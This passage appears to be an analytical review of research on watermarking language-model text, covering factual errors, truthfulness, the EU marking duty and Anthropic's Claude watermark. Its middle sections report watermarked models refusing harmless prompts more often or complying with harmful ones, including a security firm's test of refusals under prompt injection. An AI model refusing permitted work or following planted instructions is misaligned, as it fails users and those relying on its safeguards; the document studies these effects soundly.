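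Watermarks can interfere even with copying facts from a supplied text. Ajith and colleagues noticed this in translation, where a watermarked model translated "This really is a must for our nation" into French that means "This is something we really miss". Ye and colleagues later measured the effect systematically and found losses under every scheme they tried. Their results are the hardest in the literature to reconcile with the averaging argument, because some of those schemes are supposed to preserve the model's distribution.

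### A thousand questions, answered twice

The test uses Wikipedia passages that accompany Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Ye and colleagues kept passages with at least three facts of the same type and paired each with a question that asks for one or more of them. The types were numbers, names and codes, dates, and descriptions such as "relatively minor". They tested each combination of model, watermark and strength on 1,000 questions, 250 for each type of fact.

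The model answered each question once with the watermark and once without it, using the same passage, sampling settings and random seeds. The researchers then computed the net factual loss:

net loss = (answers that went from right to wrong − answers that went from wrong to right) / 1,000.

The watermark's effect is the drop in accuracy between the runs with and without it. An answer counted as wrong if it left out a required fact, changed one or contradicted the passage. Software compared numbers, names and dates with the passage, allowing for harmless differences in format, and people checked a sample of its decisions. People annotated descriptions by hand. This scoring is more reliable than a language model's rating of an explanation, because the passage determines the right answer.

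In one example, about a patient's blood sugar, the unmarked model gave a fasting range of 145–162 mg/dL and a night-time low of 78, while the watermarked model gave 145–160 and "around 73". The watermarked answer reads just as well, so a reader would have to compare it with the passage to find the errors.

### Losses at three detection rates

Ye and colleagues tested six watermarks on three open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They adjusted each watermark to a detection rate of 50%, 90% or 98%. The table gives the net loss for Llama in percentage points. Its last two columns show the effect of two remedies the researchers propose: switching the watermark off at factual tokens, and also strengthening the model's attention to the passage.

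| Watermark | 50% detection | 90% detection | 98% detection | 90%, off at factual tokens | 90%, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style tournament | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

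The other two models lost similar amounts. At 90% detection, Mistral lost 14.4 points with the green list and 2.9 with the tournament, while Qwen lost 13.7 and 2.4.

The green-list losses are large partly because the task leaves the model few choices of wording. The unmarked answers had a perplexity of only 1.45, so the watermark needed a strong boost to be detectable. Like the losses on WaterBench's short answers, these losses show the harm from watermarking text with few choices. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a moderate green list on an essay.

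SWEET, which marks only high-entropy tokens to protect program code, did slightly worse than the plain green list on every model at every detection rate. Low entropy is a poor guide to which tokens carry facts. Ye and colleagues found many factual tokens above SWEET's entropy threshold, because a name, number or date may have several plausible forms even when the passage supports only one. SWEET also marks fewer tokens, so it presumably needs a stronger boost on each to match the green list's detection rate.

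### A push at the fact, or drift before it

Ye and colleagues attribute the errors to two causes. The first is that the watermark can directly favour a wrong token, such as "160" when the model is about to write "162". The second is indirect and works through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next-token distribution. A model copying a date normally gives a lot of weight to that date in the passage, but if the watermark has already changed some of the words in the answer, the model may give the passage less weight by the time it reaches the fact. The researchers tracked this by summing the attention on the passage's relevant tokens across the model's layers at each step.

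To separate the watermark's direct effect on the factual tokens from the effect of the words before them, the researchers switched the watermark off at the factual tokens only. Any loss that disappeared must have come from the direct effect, and any that remained must have come from the earlier words. They also moved the target question within the prompt so that the model reached the fact earlier or later in its answer, keeping the passage, the fact and the detection rate the same. The loss from the direct effect stayed roughly constant, while the loss from the earlier words grew with the amount of text before the fact and became the larger of the two after about 70 tokens.

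This is good evidence that both causes operate under a green list, but it doesn't show exactly how much each contributes. Switching the watermark off at factual tokens makes it harder to detect, so the researchers strengthened it everywhere else to restore the detection rate. Some of the remaining loss may come from that extra strength.

The attention remedy compensates for the model's reduced attention to the passage. With both remedies, the green-list loss on Llama fell from 12.9 points to 0.9, and generation was hardly slower. DeCoRe, a general method for keeping a model's answers faithful to a supplied text, left a loss of 3.2 points and slowed generation by about a quarter. The comparison doesn't include an unwatermarked model with strengthened attention. If extra attention to the passage helps any model copy facts, part of the improvement is a general gain in accuracy rather than a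 repair of the watermark's effects.

The remedies also work less well on strongly marked text. At 98% detection, the green list still caused a 6.3-point drop with both remedies in place. In a second version of the blood-sugar example, the watermarked answer degenerated into misspellings such as "glucrose" and "milligrm". With both remedies, the model recovered the fasting range but wrote that the specific value was not listed.

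### Losses where theory predicts none

The averaging argument implies that neither cause should produce a net loss under a distribution-preserving watermark. The drift averages out because the model writes each possible opening as often as it would without the watermark, so its average attention to the passage stays the same.

Between two ordinary runs of the same model, the expected net loss of correct answers is zero, even if the model is accurate and has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time. The chance that the first answer is right and the second is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the chance of the reverse is the same.

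But the tournament watermark, Gumbel-max and DiPmark all lost accuracy on all three models at all three detection rates. An appendix adds three more watermarks at a 90% detection rate. Two preserve the distribution in theory: TextSeal and a version of Hu and colleagues' unbiased watermark in which the key alone determines each token. The third, MorphMark, is an adaptive watermark related to the green list. The last column of the table gives intervals recalculated from the counts.

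| Watermark | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | 95% interval in the paper | 95% interval from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' unbiased watermark | 7.1% | 3.5% | 3.6 | 3.1 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 5.6 |
| TextSeal | 7.7% | 3.8% | 3.9 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 1.8 to 6.0 |
| MorphMark | 16.4% | 4.3% | 12.1 | 11.5 to 13.7 | 9.4 to 14.8 |

If a share b of n answers goes from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right, the standard error of the net loss is

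√[ (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ].

For the unbiased watermark, the standard error is √[(0.071 + 0.035 − 0.036²) / 1,000], or 1.02 percentage points, which gives an interval of about two points either side of 3.6. The printed interval is less than a quarter as wide. MorphMark's is also too narrow, but TextSeal's is about right, so the researchers seem to have calculated the three intervals in different ways.

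The corrected intervals still exclude zero. Under the unbiased watermark, 106 answers changed, and 71 of them got worse. Between two ordinary runs, about half of such changes would be for the worse, and 71 is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected 53. Chance in the choice of questions therefore doesn't explain the loss, though the intervals don't account for variation between watermark keys.

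In the main results, the losses under Gumbel-max are also suspiciously similar across the three models. The highest and lowest differ by only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 points at the three detection rates. If Gumbel-max changes answers about as often as TextSeal, which is itself a Gumbel-max scheme, each loss has a standard error of about one point, and three models with identical true losses would typically differ by about 1.7 points. Averaging over many runs could produce such close agreement, but the paper describes only 1,000 pairs per condition. Small differences between schemes in these results therefore deserve little weight.

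### What could have produced the loss

A single unlucky key is unlikely to explain the losses on its own, though it would be the simplest explanation and the description of the set-up doesn't give the number of keys. A key should help about as often as it hurts, but at 90% detection the paper reports 11 results for watermarks that preserve the distribution in theory, and all 11 are losses. The three models also have different vocabularies, so one key would affect them in unrelated ways. The 11 results are not independent tests, because they share questions and perhaps keys.

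The sampling settings seem a more plausible cause. Ye and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and a ban on repeating any three-token sequence. According to *Utilities for Generation*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for the Transformers library, both rules count the prompt as well as the answer for most language models. The ban would therefore stop a model from copying any three consecutive tokens from the passage, which makes it a poor fit for a test of copying.

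The ban does not seem to have worked this way in the experiment. In one printed example, the unmarked model copies from its passage the legal citation "2023 WL 183472 (9th Cir.)", which is far longer than three tokens. Both rules also applied to marked and unmarked runs alike, so they can't cause a net loss if the watermark preserves the distribution that remains after they are applied. If anything, the ban on repeats makes the loss harder to explain, because it prevents any three-token context from recurring within an answer. A scheme that computes its seed from three or more tokens therefore never reuses a random number within that answer.

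The order of filtering and watermarking could matter more. The experiments used top-p filtering at 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. Google applies SynthID-Text after this filtering. Suppose instead that the software applies the watermark first, at a step where the right token has a probability of 92% and a wrong one 8%. Without a watermark, the filter would discard the wrong token. But a 30-layer tournament run before the filter gives the wrong token nearly all the probability under about 8% of keys, and the filter then keeps it. Gumbel-max would produce the same error equally often.

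This kind of fault would cause a net loss under any distribution-preserving scheme, because it lets back in the unlikely tokens that the filter is meant to remove. Ye and colleagues used public implementations where licences allowed and wrote their own otherwise. Their description of the settings doesn't give the order of the steps.

### How to strengthen a watermark that has no strength setting

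The Gumbel-max loss grew from 0.6 points at 50% detection to 5.5 points at 98%. The most likely explanation is that whatever the researchers changed to make the watermark easier to detect also changed the distribution.

The standard Gumbel-max rule has no strength setting, but changing the sampling temperature can create one, as the MarkLLM toolkit's documentation suggests for its version of the scheme. Ye and colleagues don't say that they did this. They write that marked and unmarked runs shared the same settings, including a temperature of 0.7, except in experiments that vary the watermark's strength or detectability, and the main comparison is one of those experiments.

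If the marked run used a higher temperature than the unmarked one, it would make more mistakes even without a watermark. A wrong token with a probability of 1% at a temperature of 0.7 has a probability of 3.9% at a temperature of 1. In the tests on program code, a higher temperature hurt the unmarked model more than a green list did.

The tournament can be strengthened with extra layers, which preserve the distribution, or extra candidates, which distort it. Ye and colleagues call their version "SynthID-style" and don't give the number of candidates in their set-up description. In the medical tests, detection with two candidates exceeded 90% on only one of six models. Ye and colleagues capped their answers at 300 tokens, and the answers left the model less choice. A better detector could make up some of the difference, but a 98% detection rate with two candidates would be surprising.

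The DiPmark result raises the same doubt. Its distribution-preserving form reached at most 95% in the medical tests, and earlier work found that it left summaries intact. Here it lost 6.8 points at 90% detection, more than twice the tournament's loss. Either the researchers pushed it beyond its distribution-preserving range or their implementation was faulty.

### The missing second run

The study has no seed control, meaning a second unmarked run, which would have revealed any bias in the choice of questions. Ye and colleagues define the harm as errors on questions that the unmarked model "can answer correctly". Suppose they had selected the questions that the model got right in the unmarked run, and that the model answers each one correctly 95% of the time. Any second run would miss about 5% of them, so the watermark would appear to lower accuracy by about five points even if it had no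 effect.

The researchers can't have selected every question this way, because some answers went from wrong to right. A weaker version of this selection would produce a smaller false loss, but it wouldn't explain why the Gumbel-max loss grows with the detection rate, so it could only be part of the explanation.

The remedies would shrink the measured loss whether or not the watermark had caused it, so their success doesn't rule out a false loss either. When the software switches the watermark off at a factual token, it returns to ordinary sampling with the same random seed as the unmarked run. As long as the two answers have not diverged, it will often choose the same token as the unmarked run.

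### What this means for deployed watermarks

The paper's evidence does not fully support its subtitle, *How Production Watermarking Causes LLMs to Hallucinate*. Ye and colleagues tested only open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the losses under distribution-preserving schemes may come from how those schemes were tuned. The case is much stronger for green-list watermarks, because theory predicts a loss and the cause is well understood.

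Anthropic says that its watermark is sparser in factual passages, and gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Ye and colleagues measured entropy and found that many factual tokens are less certain than that. The watermark key will therefore sometimes determine which number or name the model writes, though a distribution-preserving scheme should not make errors more common on average.

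No other group appears to have published a reply or a replication by early December 2026, two months after the paper came out. The published code includes toy examples but not the 1,000 questions, so a replication would require rebuilding the test set. The computation is modest, since Ye and colleagues needed 19 to 31 hours on a consumer graphics card for each strength setting. Ten keys at one setting would take one card about 8 to 13 days. The rerun should leave the two-candidate tournament untuned, apply it after all filtering, and report whatever detection rate results. Together with a second unmarked run on the same questions, it would show whether a net loss remains when the conditions of the averaging argument hold.

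## Truthfulness and refusals in instruction-tuned models

Developers train chat models to avoid popular myths and to decline harmful requests. This training changes the next-token distribution, which watermarks also act on. To test whether a watermark undoes some of this training, Verma and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from ten instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used a green-list watermark and one based on the Gumbel-max rule, and sampled at temperature 1.

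### Lower truthfulness scores

The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. GPT-4o-Mini scored each answer from 0 (false or nonsensical) to 5 (true and precise) by comparing it with lists of correct and incorrect answers.

In the main test, unwatermarked answers scored highest, Gumbel-max answers lower and green-list answers lowest on all four models (Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B). The paper shows these scores only as bar charts without printed values, so the exact losses are unknown. If single scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the difference between two averages over 817 questions has a standard error of about 0.07, and a gap much below 0.15 could be noise.

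Results for larger models were mixed. Mistral-Small-24B became much less truthful with a watermark, while the scores of Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B barely changed. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, truthfulness was lower with a watermark at every size, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero change for the 14B model.

The green-list loss fits the arithmetic of the earlier sections. The Gumbel-max loss needs another explanation, since that scheme should leave average scores unchanged.

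### Refusals that moved in both directions

The researchers measured safety by sending each model 3,819 prompts from collections of harmful requests and having GPT-4o-Mini label each reply safe or unsafe. They measured over-refusal (declining harmless requests) on 680 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't.

| Model | Refusals of harmless prompts, green list | Refusals of harmless prompts, Gumbel-max | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts |
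|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2% | +43.5% | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0% | −9.1% | +1.2% (green list), +3.9% (Gumbel-max) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | More |

Verma and colleagues call the Phi-3-Mini pattern "guard amplification" and the opposite pattern "guard attenuation". They point out that Phi-3-Mini produced fewer unsafe replies mainly because it refused more requests of all kinds.

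The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless prompts without a watermark, so a 43.5% increase means about 44 more refusals if it is relative, or about 296 more if it is in percentage points. In the second case, the model would refuse more than half of the harmless prompts.

In one printed example, a user asks LLaMA how to get a credit card in a dog's name. The unwatermarked reply says this is highly unlikely to work. The reply with a green-list watermark says the user must first obtain a valid identification number for the dog. Examples like this illustrate lost refusals, but the study did not compare unwatermarked replies generated with different seeds, so it does not establish how often two of them would differ in the same way.

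### Why tuned probabilities are not the whole explanation

Verma and colleagues argue that alignment training carefully tunes a model's probabilities and a watermark then shifts them without regard to meaning. Words that a refusal needs, such as "dangerous" or "authorities", may be on the red list while harmful words are on the green one. This accurately describes how a green list can damage a single reply.

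The study doesn't establish why the models moved in different directions. The researchers suggest that Phi-3-Mini refuses more because its safety-related words are more often on the red list, and that LLaMA and Mistral refuse less because theirs are more often on the green list. But the watermark makes red-list words rarer, so this would make Phi-3-Mini refuse less and the other two refuse more. A keyed hash also assigns words to the lists without regard to meaning, so a model's safety words could be red more often than other words only by chance under a particular key.

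The account fits the Gumbel-max results even less well. By the averaging argument, Gumbel-max can't change the average refusal rate, yet it changed refusals more than the green list did on both models where refusals changed noticeably. If distorted probabilities were the main cause, the green list should have had the larger effect, as it did on truthfulness.

### One draw for every opening word

The refusals fit a different explanation better: whether a model refuses usually depends on how its reply begins. Verma and colleagues cite *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2024), which found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply opens with "I'm sorry", a refusal nearly always follows.

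A chat template puts fixed text between the user's message and the reply. In Llama 3's format, this text is at least four tokens long. If the hash looks back four tokens or fewer and the key stays the same, every reply uses the same random numbers for its first word, whatever the prompt.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of opening its reply with "I'm sorry" and a 70% chance of opening with "Here" on each of many borderline prompts. Without a watermark, it refuses about 30% of them. The table shows what happens when all the prompts share one random draw for the opening. For the green-list watermark, the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and δ = 2, the settings Verma and colleagues give for their printed examples.

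| Watermark | Share of keys | Prompts refused under such a key |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 30% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 70% | 0% |
| Green list, only "I'm sorry" green | 19% | 76% |
| Green list, both openings the same colour | 62% | 30% |
| Green list, only "Here" green | 19% | 5% |

Averaged over all keys, the model refuses 30% of the time with Gumbel-max and 34% with the green list. But under any one key, Gumbel-max makes the model refuse all of these prompts or none of them.

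Real prompts differ in how likely they are to draw a refusal. Imagine that 400 of the 680 harmless prompts have a 1% chance of one, 200 have a 20% chance and 80 have a 70% chance. An ordinary model then refuses about 100, and two ordinary runs typically differ by about ten. Under Gumbel-max with a shared opening draw, the model refuses each prompt whose chance exceeds a threshold set by the key:

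| Threshold | Share of keys | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 1% | 680 |
| 1% to 20% | 19% | 280 |
| 20% to 70% | 50% | 80 |
| Above 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Average | | 100 |

With one key in five, refusals would nearly triple or rise even more, and with three in ten, they would disappear. This variation is large enough to account for the Gumbel-max increase on Phi-3-Mini if that increase was 44 refusals, and could come close to accounting for it if it was 296.

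This explanation accounts for several of the results. One key can push Phi-3-Mini towards refusals and Qwen2-7B away from them because the models have different token IDs. LLaMA and Mistral almost never refuse harmless prompts, so nearly any key would leave those results unchanged. Refusals and unsafe replies should move in opposite directions because the same first word governs both, and they did on Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B. Gumbel-max should have a larger effect than the green list because it removes all the randomness from the opening, while the green list only makes some tokens more likely.

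This explanation is still an inference, because Verma and colleagues say that the hash covers the previous h tokens but don't give a value for h or the number of keys they used. They note that Gumbel-max sampling is distortion-free only when h is large. The explanation would be ruled out if h were large enough to reach into the user's message or if each prompt had a fresh key, because different prompts would then usually get different draws.

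If the explanation is right, a provider can fix the problem by leaving the first few tokens of each reply unmarked, with little effect on detection. A provider could also mix the prompt into the seed, but a detector with only the reply couldn't then recompute the seed. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) tests a "prompt-aware" variant of SynthID-Text alongside the stock version, which uses a four-token window.

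A shared opening explains the truthfulness results less well. A key that favours "Yes" over "No" could lower the scores on a set of questions about myths, but it would be as likely to raise them on another model. All four of the main models scored lower with Gumbel-max, which would happen by chance one time in 16. This consistent drop suggests that something also changed the average probabilities.

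### Choosing the best of several answers

As a remedy, Verma and colleagues propose generating several watermarked answers and returning the one that scores highest on a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences. With two to four candidates, the watermarked models matched or beat the unmarked ones on truthfulness and gave fewer unsafe replies. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell on most models. A second reward model gave similar results.

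The gain follows from ordinary statistics. If the scores of independent answers follow a bell curve, the better of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four averages 1.03. The researchers prove a lower bound on the gain that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

This compares the best of several marked answers with a single unmarked one, so it doesn't show that the method repairs the harm from the watermark. Suppose the watermark lowers the average score by 0.3 standard deviations. The better of two marked answers would still score 0.26 above a single unmarked answer on average, but the better of two unmarked answers would score 0.56 above it, so the watermark would still lower the score by 0.3. Choosing among several answers is a good way to improve a model, but a provider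 could do it without a watermark.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity instead did not improve the reward scores of green-list answers.

### The modified Gumbel scheme

Under a single key, the standard Gumbel-max rule always produces the same answer to a prompt, so there are no alternatives to choose from. Verma and colleagues therefore added a random draw as the last step, which makes the rule equivalent to Fu and colleagues' GumbelSoft watermark at temperature 1.

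The extra draw restores only part of the variety. If two tokens are equally likely, two ordinary answers will have the same token half the time, compared with two thirds of the time for two answers from the modified scheme under one key. The candidates are therefore not independent, contrary to the proof's assumption, and the gain from choosing among them should be somewhat smaller than if they were.

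The modified scheme also distorts the distribution. For two tokens, let r be the probability of the other token divided by that of the token in question. The average probability of the token under the modified scheme is then

(1 − r + r ln r) / (1 − r)².

Under the modified scheme, a token with a probability of 90% (r = 1/9) falls to 81.6%, the figure that Verma and colleagues give. A wrong token with a probability of 1% rises to 3.7%, compared with 2.3% under a green list with δ = 2. In the earlier 20-step chain, the modified scheme would cut the success rate from 82% to 47%, and the green list would cut it to 63%.

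Given these numbers, the truthfulness scores may be lower because the single-answer tests also used the modified scheme. In the paper's introduction, the researchers say they evaluated this scheme alongside the green list on the four main models, and their description of the software mentions only those two watermarks. However, they describe the Gumbel watermark in the single-answer results as designed to be distortion-free, which fits only the standard rule. If they did use the modified scheme, the averaging argument never applied to their results, and theory predicts a loss on every model.

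The modified scheme's distortion alone can't explain the refusals. It pulls every probability towards the middle, so it would make a model refuse more harmless prompts and also answer more harmful ones. Neither Phi-3-Mini nor Qwen2-7B behaved that way. A shared opening would still have an effect, though a weaker one. For prompts with a 30% chance of refusal, the refusal rate would rise above 79% with a tenth of keys and fall below 5% with another tenth.

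Producing two candidates doubles the text the model has to generate, and producing four quadruples it. The user's wait grows by less, because the software can generate the candidates in parallel and process the prompt only once. The reward model then needs one pass over each candidate. On 1,024 prompts and three models, choosing the better of two answers changed the detector's F1 score by less than 0.01 in every case. However, the detector's false-alarm rate was between 4% and 10%, much higher than the 1% that most studies use.

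### A security company's test of SynthID-Text

In September 2026, press reports such as *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) warned that watermarks could make models less secure. They were based on a new study, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, by Andrea Siposova. Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, tested a different watermark, SynthID-Text in its distribution-preserving setting, on six models. It measured whether models refused harmful requests and whether AI agents called the right software tools. It also measured whether models still refused under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads.

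Lasso Security reports that the watermark changed refusals and tool calls, and that the size of the effect depended on the model and the key. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the study, reports that the largest increase in compliance with harmful requests was 12.5 percentage points. It also reports that churn, the share of cases in which the watermarked and unwatermarked runs had different outcomes, rose from 6.0% to 23.5% on Gemma-3-27B under prompt injection.

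Churn is weak evidence of harm, because two ordinary runs also disagree. If a model refuses each prompt 86% of the time, two independent runs give different outcomes on about 24% of prompts. Lasso Security compared the churn from the watermark with the churn from a change of temperature, and found that the watermark caused more on some models. But a temperature change may understate ordinary churn. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at 0.7. If both runs use the same random numbers, the outcome changes on only 8% of prompts. Keeping the temperature at 1 and replacing the random numbers would change it on 32%. This watermark also replaces the random numbers, so the right comparison would be a second unwatermarked run with a new seed.

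The 12.5-point increase is more worrying because random disagreement should cancel out, and this did not. It is also the largest of several results, so some of it may be luck. The effect depends on the key, which supports the explanation from shared opening draws. If the watermark weakened refusals in general, it should do so under every key, whereas a shared draw would make a model refuse less under some keys and more under others. Tool calls have the same weakness. The tool's name often follows fixed formatting, so the key would favour the same tool whenever more than one was plausible.

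Nemecek and colleagues included a seed control, but their experiment can't show whether SynthID-Text changes how often models refuse. They used open-ended questions that models rarely decline and dropped any prompt for which one of the three runs produced a refusal or an empty reply. As with program code, a provider could measure refusals under several keys before choosing one.

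## The European marking duty and the Claude watermark

European law requires providers to mark the text their systems generate and to make the mark detectable, but it sets no standard for the accuracy of the marked text. A provider could test several watermark keys before launch and discard any that damages code or changes refusals, though the law does not require this.

### Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

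The Act leaves the choice of technique to the provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a method is technically feasible if existing technology makes it possible for the type of content in question, regardless of a company's money or staff. Providers need not adopt experimental methods, but they must keep up as accepted practice improves. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

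The duty does not apply to systems that help with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, or uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The Commission counts grammar correction, spellchecking and translation among the exempt uses. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. According to *Watermarking*, this delay comes from a regulation that amended the Act in July, and it applies only to the marking duty. Providers do not have to mark text that their systems generated before August.

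Few other laws affect the wording of text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible notices on AI-generated text and hidden labels in file metadata, but they only encourage watermarks inside the content, so providers don't have to change how a model picks its words. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

### What the Code of Practice adds

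Most of the detail on the marking duty is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that signatories can rely on the code to show compliance. A provider that does not sign must prove that its own measures are adequate.

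Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Free-form text is plain characters, such as a chatbot's reply, and can't carry metadata. The drafters exempt shorter text because current methods often can't mark it with even basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. They also accept that a watermark is less reliable on text just over 200 tokens than on very long text, so a provider may let only verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, use its text detector until better detectors exist.

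The Code does not set a required detection rate, so the 99% rate in the medical study by Rieff and colleagues was the researchers' estimate of what regulators would need. Signatories must measure their detector's errors on marked and unmarked text of various lengths and subjects, and show that the error rates are low. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may use their own.

There is also no rule about predictable passages. Signatories have to mark the text as a whole but not every token, so a provider could switch off the watermark at names, dates and numbers, as Ye and colleagues proposed, if enough signal remained in the rest of the text.

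The only requirement about text quality is that people must not be able to perceive the watermark. A green-list watermark that produced fluent text with more factual errors could meet it, because a reader usually can't see that a date is wrong. Signatories also promise to seek the best balance between effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. That list does not include accuracy, so the Code gives a provider no explicit reason to weaken a watermark that causes errors.

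A provider could log every answer, without changing its wording, and later check whether a given passage matches one in the log. The drafters call logging potentially appropriate for text but do not accept it as sufficient on its own, and they mention its costs and privacy risks. A signatory must therefore still watermark its text.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's plan became widely known around 11 August 2026, when AI World published *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026). Anthropic had updated a help page to say that new Claude models embed a watermark in their text, but it did not explain the method. PPC Land noted that the company also promised a way to detect the watermark but gave no date.

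Anthropic explained the method in a post on 14 August. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and it applies worldwide because the company does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality, and that its internal tests found no change in the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. The company published no figures from those tests.

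The post also says that the watermark is not applied where an exact output is required. For example, it has no influence after "2 + 2 =", where only "4" is correct. This could describe a cutoff that turns the watermark off whenever entropy is low, or it could describe any scheme of this kind, since the key has almost no effect when one token has nearly all the probability. If there is a cutoff, the watermark might not apply to a name or number that the model is moderately uncertain about; otherwise, the key would sometimes determine which name or number appears.

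Anthropic has not published the number of tournament layers, the number of candidates per match or any entropy cutoff. Its most informative statement is that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words. If that is exactly true, the watermark preserves the distribution, which for SynthID-Text means two candidates per match. By the averaging argument, the average accuracy of single answers would then stay the same. Google was more specific in 2024, when it said it used the non-distortionary version in Gemini.

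By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from the old Claude Opus 3 to the new Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark covers Anthropic's own products and most of these models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. On six older models, it may be unreliable when a customer changes the temperature or the settings that discard unlikely tokens. Anthropic's detector was still in private preview. It was open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output.

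Anthropic marks more than European law requires:

| Type of text | European rules | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form text over 200 tokens | Watermark required by the Code | Marked |
| Shorter text | Exempt under the Code | Marked, but often undetectable |
| Grammar correction | Exempt | Only the words Claude chooses are marked |
| Translation | Exempt | Marked |
| Source code | Outside the duty | Marked where there is a choice of tokens |
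| Hidden reasoning | Outside the duty | Not stated |
| Medical text | No general exemption | Marked |

Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, criticises this breadth. A watermark applied at the level of the model marks a corrected comma as well as a full draft, so it also covers uses that lawmakers chose to exempt. This is a fair objection to Anthropic's design, but it has little bearing on quality. The article also describes the watermark as nudging the model towards one of two groups of words, which is a green list and not the method Anthropic later described.

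### Where other providers stand

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed the part of the Code that covers providers, Search Engine Journal reported in August. Google had already been marking text in its Gemini app for two years. The Monash Lens article *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* calls Anthropic the first major AI lab to implement the new requirement, which is true only if Google's earlier system does not count.

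OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it. According to Search Engine Journal, a company survey had found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use it less if it were watermarked. Nemecek and colleagues recount that OpenAI also feared a detector would wrongly flag many texts and that the burden would fall more heavily on non-native speakers. By early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a text watermark for ChatGPT, although the transition period for older systems has ended.

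The survey shows why a provider might prefer a weak watermark or none. Users who think the watermark harms the text can leave for a competitor, whether or not it does.

### The objection that no loss is acceptable

Some users cancelled their subscriptions in response to Anthropic's announcement. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

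John Gruber gave the fullest version of the complaint on his technology blog, Daring Fireball, in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a writing tool should always choose the best word it can. In his view, users accept compromises between quality, speed and cost because they benefit from all three, whereas a watermark benefits someone else and affects even private conversations that nobody will ever check.

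An unmarked chatbot samples its words at random, so it sometimes writes lower-ranked ones, and a distribution-preserving watermark leaves those words as common as before on average over keys. Gruber concludes that a watermark must make text worse by definition, because it sometimes lowers the probability of the model's best word and raises that of a worse one. That shift does happen at a single step under a single key, but the argument assumes that an unmarked chatbot always writes its best word.

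Someone who wants the top-ranked word every time therefore objects to random sampling itself, and could ask for a temperature of zero. That request conflicts with the marking duty, which has no exception for users who prefer the model's first choice. A distribution-preserving watermark replaces the randomness in sampling, and a model that always picks its most likely token has no randomness to replace, so the provider could mark the text only by changing some of those picks.

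Gruber describes the method as a choice between green and red words. That fits a green-list watermark, for which a loss is expected, but not the method Anthropic says it uses. Gruber also dismisses the Gemini test because users would not click thumbs-down over a slightly worse word. That is a reasonable criticism of a crude measure, but the results Gruber quotes show no sign of a small loss. The watermarked model got slightly more thumbs-up and slightly fewer thumbs-down, and neither difference was statistically significant.

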